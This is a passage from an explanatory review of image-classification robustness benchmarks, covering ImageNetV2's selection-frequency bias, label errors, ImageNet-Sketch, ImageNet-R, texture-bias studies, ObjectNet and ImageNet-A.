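Recht et al. set aside five groups of 50,000 training images. For each group, they retrained ResNet-50 with the old validation images in the group's place, then tested it on the group. Top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the validation set and about 92.6% on every group, compared with 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If years of tuning had made the validation images unusually easy for ResNet-50, the other groups should have been harder. This is decent evidence against the constant form of overfitting too, although researchers also tune their designs to fit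 the training images well.

Several other explanations explain little of the drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of training images, but they account for only 0.6 percentage points of the drop for a model with 93% accuracy. Retuning the training settings of one network raised its accuracy on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Whatever makes the new images harder is also not easy to detect. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, though it had only 3,200 images to learn from.

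### Selection frequency

The best clue came from the Mechanical Turk votes. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as showing the class. An obvious throne might get 100%, and a throne half hidden in a cluttered room might get 60%.

The main version of ImageNetV2 matches the distribution of selection frequencies in the old validation set. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures were in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. They did this class by class because some classes confuse people more than others. For example, many workers took "nail" to mean a fingernail instead of the metal fastener.

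They also built two easier versions from the same pool of candidates.

| Version | How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same distribution as the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | any with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

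The original validation images averaged 0.71 with the same workers. "ImageNetV2" on its own usually means the MatchedFrequency version, which the results above use.

All three versions contain hand-checked photographs from Flickr, yet the average score is 14 points higher on the easiest than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet, so a seemingly minor decision about which correct images to keep can affect accuracy as much as years of research on models. The final check by hand did not cause the drop, since it raised accuracy by about four points.

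### Why the results fall on a line

The straight line works for neural networks but fails for much weaker models. It predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which actually score 24.1%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a). Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. A line through just AlexNet and PNASNet on this scale predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors.

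They also showed how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

To find the model's accuracy, let Z be a standard normal variable independent of τ. By definition, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z ≤ s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ ≤ s. The sum Z + τ is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Averaging over all images therefore gives:

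accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, the Φ disappears. Writing a₁ and a₂ for the model's probit accuracies on the old and new test sets:

a₁ = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

a₂ = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for s and putting the answer into the second gives a straight line:

a₂ = u·a₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The equation no longer contains the skill s, so every model lies on the same line. If the new images are harder on average, μ₂ is larger than μ₁, so v is negative and the line moves down.

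For example, let σ be 1 for both sets, and let the average difficulty be 0 for the old images and 0.5 for the new ones. A model with skill 0.5 gets 64% on the old set and 50% on the new one. A model with skill 1.5 gets 86% and 76%. The better model scores 22 points higher than the other on the old images and 26 points higher on the new ones, a slope of about 1.2 on the ordinary scale.

Harder pictures alone can therefore produce a slope above 1. This fits the explanation Recht and colleagues favour, but it also slightly weakens the argument from the slope. If harder images would have given a slope of 1.2 without any tuning, a small amount of growing overfitting could pull it down to 1.11 unnoticed. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The model treats difficulty as a single number and doesn't explain what makes a picture difficult.

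### The bias from noisy votes

The new images in MatchedFrequency are harder than the old ones, which is odd if selection frequency measures how easy an image is, because the two sets match on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it. The errors don't cancel, because the old images had already passed a strict selection and the new candidates had not.

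An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose every picture is either clear, so that 90% of workers would pick it, or ambiguous, so that 60% would. The old validation set is mostly clear pictures, and the Flickr pool is mostly ambiguous ones. Selecting the pictures that got exactly eight votes out of ten keeps 19.4% of the clear pictures and 12.1% of the ambiguous ones.

| | Old validation set | Flickr pool |
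|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 800 | 300 |
| Ambiguous pictures | 200 | 700 |
| Clear pictures with eight votes | 155 | 58 |
| Ambiguous pictures with eight votes | 24 | 85 |
| Share of eight-vote pictures that are clear | 87% | 41% |

Every picture in the last row has an observed selection frequency of 0.8. But the true frequency averages 0.86 for the old pictures and 0.72 for the Flickr ones, because many ambiguous Flickr pictures happened to get eight votes. Someone who replaces an old eight-vote picture with a new one will usually get a harder picture, and can't tell this from the votes already collected.

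Engstrom and colleagues also worked this out for smooth distributions. Let true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. After matching on n votes per image, the new test set follows this mixture:

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new set is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the split would be 91% and 9%, so adding workers reduces the bias, but some remains with any finite number.

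To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both test sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the original experiment, the new images had averaged slightly higher, 73% to 71%. The 40-worker study paid more and accepted only workers with good records, which probably explains why both averages rose. To check that these changes had not created the gap, they returned to the original votes, matching images on five votes each and keeping the rest for checking. The selected images averaged 71% on the votes used for matching and 69% on the others. Matching on five workers instead of ten also increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

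They then estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies really matched the old ones.

| Method | Remaining drop, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Reweight the new images using the 40 votes | 5.7 |
| Reweight, then estimate the leftover bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies behind the votes | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

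Even with 40 votes, the estimated frequency for each image is noisy, so the simple reweighting leaves some bias. The last method treats each vote count as a random draw that depends on the image's true frequency, and fits the distribution of true frequencies that best explains the counts. It relies on assumptions about the shape of that distribution, but the result changed little when Engstrom and colleagues made the model more or less flexible.

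The correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 in their measurements to 1.01 ± 0.09. This still rules out overfitting on the scale of the earlier 0.5 example. But it no longer clearly supports the claim that newer models lose less accuracy on new images, and the interval allows for slightly diminishing returns.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real difference between the distributions, from overfitting, or from bias that the analysis missed. Engstrom and colleagues give two reasons to suspect more bias. First, some workers tick almost everything and others almost nothing, which adds noise that the researchers' model does not account for. Second, the original images have passed two rounds of human judgment, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only one.

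One reply to the correction is that people classify ImageNetV2 images about as well as the originals, so a model as robust as a person would not lose accuracy even if the matching did make the pictures harder. This seems right, but it addresses whether models should cope with somewhat harder photographs, while the correction estimates how much accuracy would have dropped in a more faithful repetition of ImageNet, which is about four points or less. Nobody in this dispute denies that models do worse on the harder photographs. It is still unclear what accounts for the last few points of the drop, and what visible property makes pictures with lower selection frequencies hard for a network.

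### Wrong and incomplete labels

A model can also lose accuracy because a label is wrong or incomplete. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard has at least three correct answers among ImageNet's classes, but top-1 accuracy accepts only one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models score much worse on pictures with several objects. If ImageNetV2 contains more of these pictures than the original test set, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring.

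Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the old validation set. They used six models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five people checked the proposed labels. The new labels, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), allow several answers per image, and ReaL accuracy counts a model's top answer as correct if it matches any of them. Beyer and colleagues dropped the 3,163 images left without a label.

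Each point of accuracy gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points in ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the recent progress came from learning patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, a leading model in 2020, matched it 71% of the time.

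ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to detecting this kind of overfitting because Recht and colleagues deliberately copied the labelling procedure, so a model that has learned the procedure's quirks should benefit on both test sets. The steady slope between old and new accuracy therefore shows that progress carries over to new images with ImageNet-style labels, but not necessarily that models recognise objects better. The recent relabelling by Volkov and colleagues is consistent with this. Their corrected labels raise the accuracy of models trained on labelled images by at most 1.2%, but raise that of multimodal language models, which have usually had less exposure to ImageNet's labels, by 5–6%.

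Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that labels explain much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. They tested 315 models, which lost about 6 to 14 points under ordinary scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the range was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They attribute the difference to the share of pictures with more than one valid label, which they put at about 48% for ImageNetV2 and 16% for the original set.

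But those two percentages come from different labelling efforts. The labels for the old set are ReaL, and those for ImageNetV2 come from the group's earlier paper, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the second effort assigned extra labels more generously, more predictions on the new images would count as correct, and that alone would shrink the gap. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier study that hand-labelled 1,000 images from each set and found rates of 30.0% and 34.4%. A difference of about four points could explain far less than one of 32.

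A fairer comparison uses the same judges for both sets. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers examine the mistakes of a very large network with 89.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Of 676 apparent mistakes on the old validation images, 44% were acceptable answers, unclear cases or faults in the label. The paper's title comes from one of these, an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the model predicted to be "bagel". The panel also reviewed a sample of 100 of the network's mistakes on ImageNetV2, and 47 were of this kind. The remaining mistakes were about equally serious on both sets, with 41% and 42% obviously wrong to a person.

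If nearly half of the apparent mistakes on both sets are actually correct predictions, better labels would cut both error rates, and the gap between them, by nearly half. This is a rough estimate, because the sample of 100 is small and the panel had already given the model credit for known extra labels. Still, it suggests that label errors explain part of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it.

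Bad labels are concentrated among the images that models most often misclassify. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. Those models correctly classified 23% of the selected images and 45% of the ones whose labels were confirmed on checking, compared with 72% of ImageNetV2 as a whole.

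## Images ImageNet left out: drawings, sketches and ObjectNet's unusual photographs

The ImageNetV2 team copied ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, while other researchers collected the kinds of picture that ImageNet lacks. ImageNet's workers were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so the test sets ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist almost entirely of them. ImageNet also drew on Flickr, where people post the photographs they want others to see, so it has few pictures of objects in odd places, such as a hammer lying on a bed. ObjectNet consists of pictures like that, which paid workers took in their own homes.

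### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test whether a model trained on ImageNet's photographs could recognize the same objects in sketches. Earlier sketch collections had 7, 125 or 345 classes, and none matched ImageNet's list.

Haohan Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, accepting only black-and-white results. They started with 100 images per class and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. The final set has 50 images per class, or 50,000 in total, the same as the ImageNet validation set. Some classes had fewer than 50 usable sketches, and the team filled the gaps with flipped and rotated copies, so the set contains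 somewhat fewer than 50,000 distinct drawings.

AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 12.0% of these sketches. It labeled an Afghan hound a mop and a stethoscope a hook, which suggests that it does poorly because it relies on details like the strands of fur or the curve of the tube and ignores the rest.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove this tendency through training. They attached small classifiers to an early layer of AlexNet, each using information from only one location in the picture, and trained the network to make these classifiers fail. The network then had to combine information from several locations. Accuracy on the sketches rose to only 13.1%. The retrained network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that AlexNet had gotten wrong, but it misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet had gotten right, including three keyboards that it labeled as crossword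 puzzles.

### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) covers many more styles. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced the dataset, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, graffiti, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video game graphics.

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, partly because some objects are rarely drawn. Renditions of radiators, for example, are harder to find than renditions of strawberries. Using fewer classes was also meant to keep the labels reliable and ensure that a model's mistakes were serious. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, annotators would have had to decide whether a cartoon dog was a Norwich or a Norfolk terrier.

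Most of the pictures come from Flickr searches that combine a class with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers used a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface to pick out the results that showed the class. Graduate students then checked by hand that each remaining picture had the correct label and fitted only that one.

The team also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for their classes. They left out mirrored copies, completely black images and the "pirate ship" class, whose images Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. Because the two test sets share pictures, a model's results on them are not independent.

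ResNet-50 gets 63.9% of ImageNet-R wrong, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. Its usual ImageNet error is much higher, at 23.9%, presumably because these 200 classes are easier to tell apart. A larger network, ResNet-152, does a little better on both, with errors of 58.7% and 6.8%. People recognize scenes in line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in photographs, according to an older experiment cited in the ImageNet-R paper, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable.

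### The texture-bias hypothesis

One explanation for these results is that ImageNet models recognize objects more by texture, such as fur, skin or a repeated pattern, than by overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed and tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across the whole picture and combines their outputs layer by layer. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet are all CNNs. The common view had been that their layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

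They first showed people and four CNNs the same objects as photographs, silhouettes and edge drawings. The CNNs did far worse than people on silhouettes, and the difference was even bigger on edge drawings. The networks might fail on edge drawings because the drawings lack texture, or because they look unlike anything in the training data.

They therefore made pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

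shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network answers "cat" 15 times, "elephant" 53 times and something else 32 times, its shape bias is 15/68, or 22%. The 32 other answers do not affect it.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The bias is unsurprising after standard training, because a model can classify many ImageNet images using only small patches. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9×9 pixels and cannot relate one patch to another. It reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the normal version.

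They also showed that the bias depends on the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this version had a shape bias of 81%. It was more robust than the ordinary network to every distortion they tried except blurring, but its accuracy on normal photographs was 60%, compared with the ordinary network's 76%. Training on both versions restored most of the lost accuracy.

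Renditions are a natural test of the hypothesis. An embroidered lighthouse has the shape of a lighthouse but the texture of thread, so a network that depends on texture should do badly on such images, and ResNet-50 does. Training on images with altered textures lowers the error on ImageNet-R by several points, which is also consistent with the hypothesis. But renditions, like the edge drawings, change more than texture. A rendition can also change the colours, background and proportions, so a high error on ImageNet-R doesn't show which change caused it.

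### Texture or local shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the hypothesis and criticises the cue-conflict experiment on three grounds. The "texture" taken from a picture of clocks or chairs also includes colours and pieces of outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a CNN more evidence for the texture answer. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

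Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture and converted pictures to grey to remove colour. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or a face. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

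| | Texture reduced | Colour removed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces even this reliance. The result for the 6×6 grid is hard to explain if the network only recognizes textures, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square untouched. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid. A standard ResNet-50 seems to need patterns that fit in the larger squares but not in the smaller ones.

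The comparison between texture and shape is less convincing, because the treatments were not equally strong. The team found that the filter left 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Removing more of the texture might have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by much more than a fifth. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

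They also found that the features a network relies on depend on the kind of images it was trained on. A ResNet-50 trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when they reduced texture than one trained on everyday photographs. This makes sense, since a field is recognisable mostly by its texture. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. These differences are a reason not to expect a method that reduces texture bias in photographs to help with every other kind of image.

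The two sides agree that a standard ResNet-50 depends on small-scale detail more than people do, but disagree about what to call that detail. Their disagreement matters fairly little for sketches and renditions. A cartoonist replaces fur with a flat colour and also simplifies the eyes and paws, so both sides predict that the network will do badly.

### How workers took ObjectNet's photographs

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to break the link between objects and their usual surroundings. In most collections, a frying pan appears in a kitchen, the right way up and seen from a normal angle, so a model can use the stove to guess the pan. The team hired Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects and had software choose at random from 600 combinations of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45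 degrees) and 50 rotations.

Each photograph took about a minute and a half:

1. The worker chose an object they had at home from a list of ten, or asked for ten others. The list favoured classes that still had few pictures.
2. The worker's phone described the object in one to four words. It showed no example picture, because an example might have led everyone to choose a similar-looking teapot. (Forks and spoons got a rough sketch, since workers could not agree which side was which.)
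3. An animation showed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the usual position into the assigned one. Another animation showed where to hold the camera.
4. The worker took the object to the assigned room, put it in position and lined it up with a box drawn over the camera image.
5. After taking the picture, the worker confirmed that it showed the right object and was not too blurry.

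Workers usually got the rotation right to within about 20 degrees. 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. The most common problem, in 23% of cases, was that people who didn't own an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The checkers kept photographs that were merely hard to recognize, to avoid biasing the set towards easy ones.

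ObjectNet has 313 classes with about 160 pictures each, and 113 of the classes also exist in ImageNet. It includes only objects that people can safely pick up and move around indoors, so there are no beds, fire alarms or pets. Random assignment did not remove every link between an object's class and how it appears in the picture. Workers held some objects in their hands more often than others, and some classes usually come in particular colours.

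ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence terms on Hugging Face forbid using it to tune the parameters of any model. They also require anyone who posts one of its pictures online to keep the one-pixel red border around it, which makes the picture easier to trace if it leaks into training data. Testers remove the border before running a model on the picture.

### The 40–45% drop and its causes

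Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40–45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. Newer networks scored higher on both sets, but the gap did not shrink.

Individual classes varied enormously. ResNet-152 recognized 60–80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

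Every photograph is labeled with its assigned room, viewpoint and rotation, so the team could also break down the results by factor. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The team concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop, and reported that keeping only the best settings mostly returns accuracy to ImageNet levels.

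These gaps are probably too large, because of how the team calculated them. They ranked the settings separately for each class, from most to least accurate, and then averaged the ranked results over all classes. Some setting always comes first, even if only by luck. Suppose the room made no difference at all, and a class had 40 photographs in each of the four rooms and a true accuracy of 29% everywhere. The standard error for each room would be

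√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.072

or 7.2 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of four such results is about 2.06 standard errors, or 15 points, the same as the reported gap for background. The gap expected from luck is smaller for classes with very low or very high accuracy, so there is some room for a real effect. But the size of that effect is unclear, and choosing the best settings after seeing the results exaggerates the recovery in the same way.

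A separate experiment gives better evidence that the pictures are hard for more than superficial reasons. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its pictures. If the difficulty came from something simple, such as the look of phone photographs, a few examples should have removed most of it.

| ObjectNet pictures per class used for retraining | Top-1 accuracy on shared classes |
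|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

In an earlier study that the team cites, eight pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. The gain here was ten points. But the team changed only the last layer, so retraining the whole network might have helped more.

### Borji's objection

In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji argued that part of the drop comes from testing object recognition, which means naming one object, on photographs better suited to object detection, which means finding and naming each object in a scene. ImageNet photographs usually show a single object close up, but an ObjectNet photograph labelled "banana" might show the banana on a table beside a mug and a laptop. A model that answers "laptop" gets no credit.

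To separate the two problems, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10–15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. In the banana class, it rose from 27% to 70%.

Borji also ran whole pictures through his own code, and cropping improved on those results by 20–30 points. This gain is larger than the one measured against the published scores because his own scores on whole pictures were lower. He suspected that Barbu and colleagues had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each picture, which he did not do, but he could not check because their code was not available.

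A large gap remained in either case. Subtracting 10–15 points from the original drop leaves about 25–35 points. Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the networks do very badly on ObjectNet.

The gain from cropping is also an imperfect measure of the confusion between recognition and detection. Besides removing the other objects, cropping removes most of the background, which is one of the things ObjectNet is meant to vary, and makes the object larger. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from undoing the distribution shift. Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with whole ImageNet ones, although cropping might raise accuracy on ImageNet too.

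Researchers disagree about how cluttered ObjectNet's pictures are. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, with many backgrounds "not particularly cluttered". Borji thought the pictures were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but as of 2020 he had not measured this.

In a later paper, *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested object detectors, which are designed for scenes with several objects, on ObjectNet pictures from 29 categories that also appear in COCO, a standard detection dataset. EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding and naming objects. So ObjectNet remains difficult even when a model can name every object it detects. The drop may be overstated, because Borji marked only one object per picture, so a detector could lose points for correctly finding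 a second.

No model should be expected to score 100% on ObjectNet. While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels and objects he thought people would struggle to identify. Some classes, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags, are easy to confuse.

### What each design can separate

| | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
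| Classes | 1,000 | 200 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet |
| Source | Google Images | mainly Flickr, plus ImageNet-Sketch | photographs taken for the test |
| Main change | black-and-white drawings | many artistic styles and materials | random room, viewpoint and rotation |

ObjectNet randomizes named factors, so it supports some conclusions that the other two sets cannot. Because software assigned the rooms, the kitchen and bedroom photographs of a class should differ only in the room, apart from chance and the pictures that the checkers rejected. If a model does consistently worse in bedrooms, the bedroom is the likely cause. Nobody assigned styles in ImageNet-R. Its toys and tattoos may differ in class, background and amount of detail, so a lower score on tattoos has several possible explanations.

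This advantage applies only to comparisons within ObjectNet. The 40–45 point drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet reflects the three named factors together with differences that nobody randomized, including the cameras, the lighting, the clutter and the particular objects people own.

### Recent scores

Models trained on far more data have closed much of the accuracy gap on all three sets. The accuracies below come from *DINOv3*, which used the same method as for ImageNet-C.

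| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |

ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on ImageNet-R, and ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet. Three of the models in the table score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-R has only 200 fairly distinct classes. ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on ordinary photographs of those classes, and the best models now do about as well on renditions.

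Models score lowest on ImageNet-Sketch. It includes all 1,000 classes, and a small black-and-white drawing may not contain enough information to tell one terrier from another. Its images were also checked less thoroughly than ImageNet-R's, as the "pirate ship" class showed, so wrong labels probably account for some of the remaining errors.

Progress on renditions is hard to interpret because the web is full of drawings, so a web-trained model's training data may have included many of them. Photographs like ObjectNet's are probably less common online, and models rank slightly differently on that benchmark. ViT-22B, a very large network trained on billions of labelled images, reached 94.3% on ImageNet-R but only 74.3% on ObjectNet, although its testers used a slightly different procedure.

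Some papers instead report "zero-shot" scores, for models that learned from captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels. The tester writes a sentence for each class, and the model picks the one that best fits the picture. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its model, PEcore, beat all others of this type on average across a group of ImageNet variants that includes these three.

The wording of the sentences can give the model information about the kind of shift that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of adversarial robustness, put "This is a sketch of a" before the class name for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. For ObjectNet it used the same sentence as for ImageNet, "This is a photo of a", which doesn't indicate that a chair may be upside down.

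## Test images selected by a model's own errors: ImageNet-A and video frames

The ObjectNet team got difficult photographs by telling people where to put the object and how to turn it. A cheaper method, called adversarial filtering, is to download a huge number of ordinary photographs, run a classifier on them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), and they say nobody had collected an image dataset this way before.

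### How two ResNet-50s chose the images

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They avoided rare classes, classes that have changed a lot since 2012 (iPods) and classes that often appear in the background (valleys). The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife sightings.

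The filter consisted of two ResNet-50s, which each looked at ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was out if either network got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, so near misses did not survive. The team then limited how often each confusion could appear, because some of them, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common. Finally, graduate students picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the numbers went like this:

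| Step | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Remove those that the ResNet-50s recognize | 8,925 |
| Allow each confusion at most 15 times | 1,452 |
| Select by hand | 80 |

The full set has 7,500 photographs. The team estimates that its graduate students classify about 90% of them correctly.

ImageNet-A includes about one dragonfly photograph in a thousand, though the students could have picked hundreds more with more time. A low score therefore shows that a model has failures of this kind, but not how often it would fail on the photographs people post.

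Hendrycks and colleagues call these pictures "natural adversarial examples". Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, they have no altered pixels, because filtering only selects photographs that a model already gets wrong. The mistakes also transfer to more kinds of network. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a study in which most perturbed images made for one network fooled only networks of the same family. ImageNet-A was hard for every family they tested, with accuracies of 1.8% for AlexNet, 2.1% for VGG-19 and 2.2% for DenseNet-121. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes.

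After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, the team thought many mistakes came from backgrounds. Networks associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In successive video frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. These explanations are impressions, and nobody counted how many of the 7,500 images each one covers.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, which tests whether a model can detect images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, instead of how well it generalizes. The dataset contains 2,000 such images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of those classes.

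### The bend in the accuracy curve

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet rises at a fairly steady rate with accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the way the images were filtered.

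An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the filter model correctly classifies 900 photographs in a pool of 1,000, and the other 100 become the new test set. Suppose also that the same photographs are hard for all models, so a better model correctly classifies every photograph that a worse one does, plus some more.

| Model | Correct in the full pool | Correct in the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
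| Weak model | 800 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 |
| Filter model | 900 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 |
| Slightly better model | 920 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 |
| Much better model | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 100 |

The weak model and the filter model differ by ten points on the full pool, but the filtered set contains none of the pictures that separate them. Every picture that a better model adds must come from the 100 that the filter kept, so two points on the pool become twenty. If the filter's accuracy is a, a better model with accuracy b scores

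(b − a) / (1 − a)

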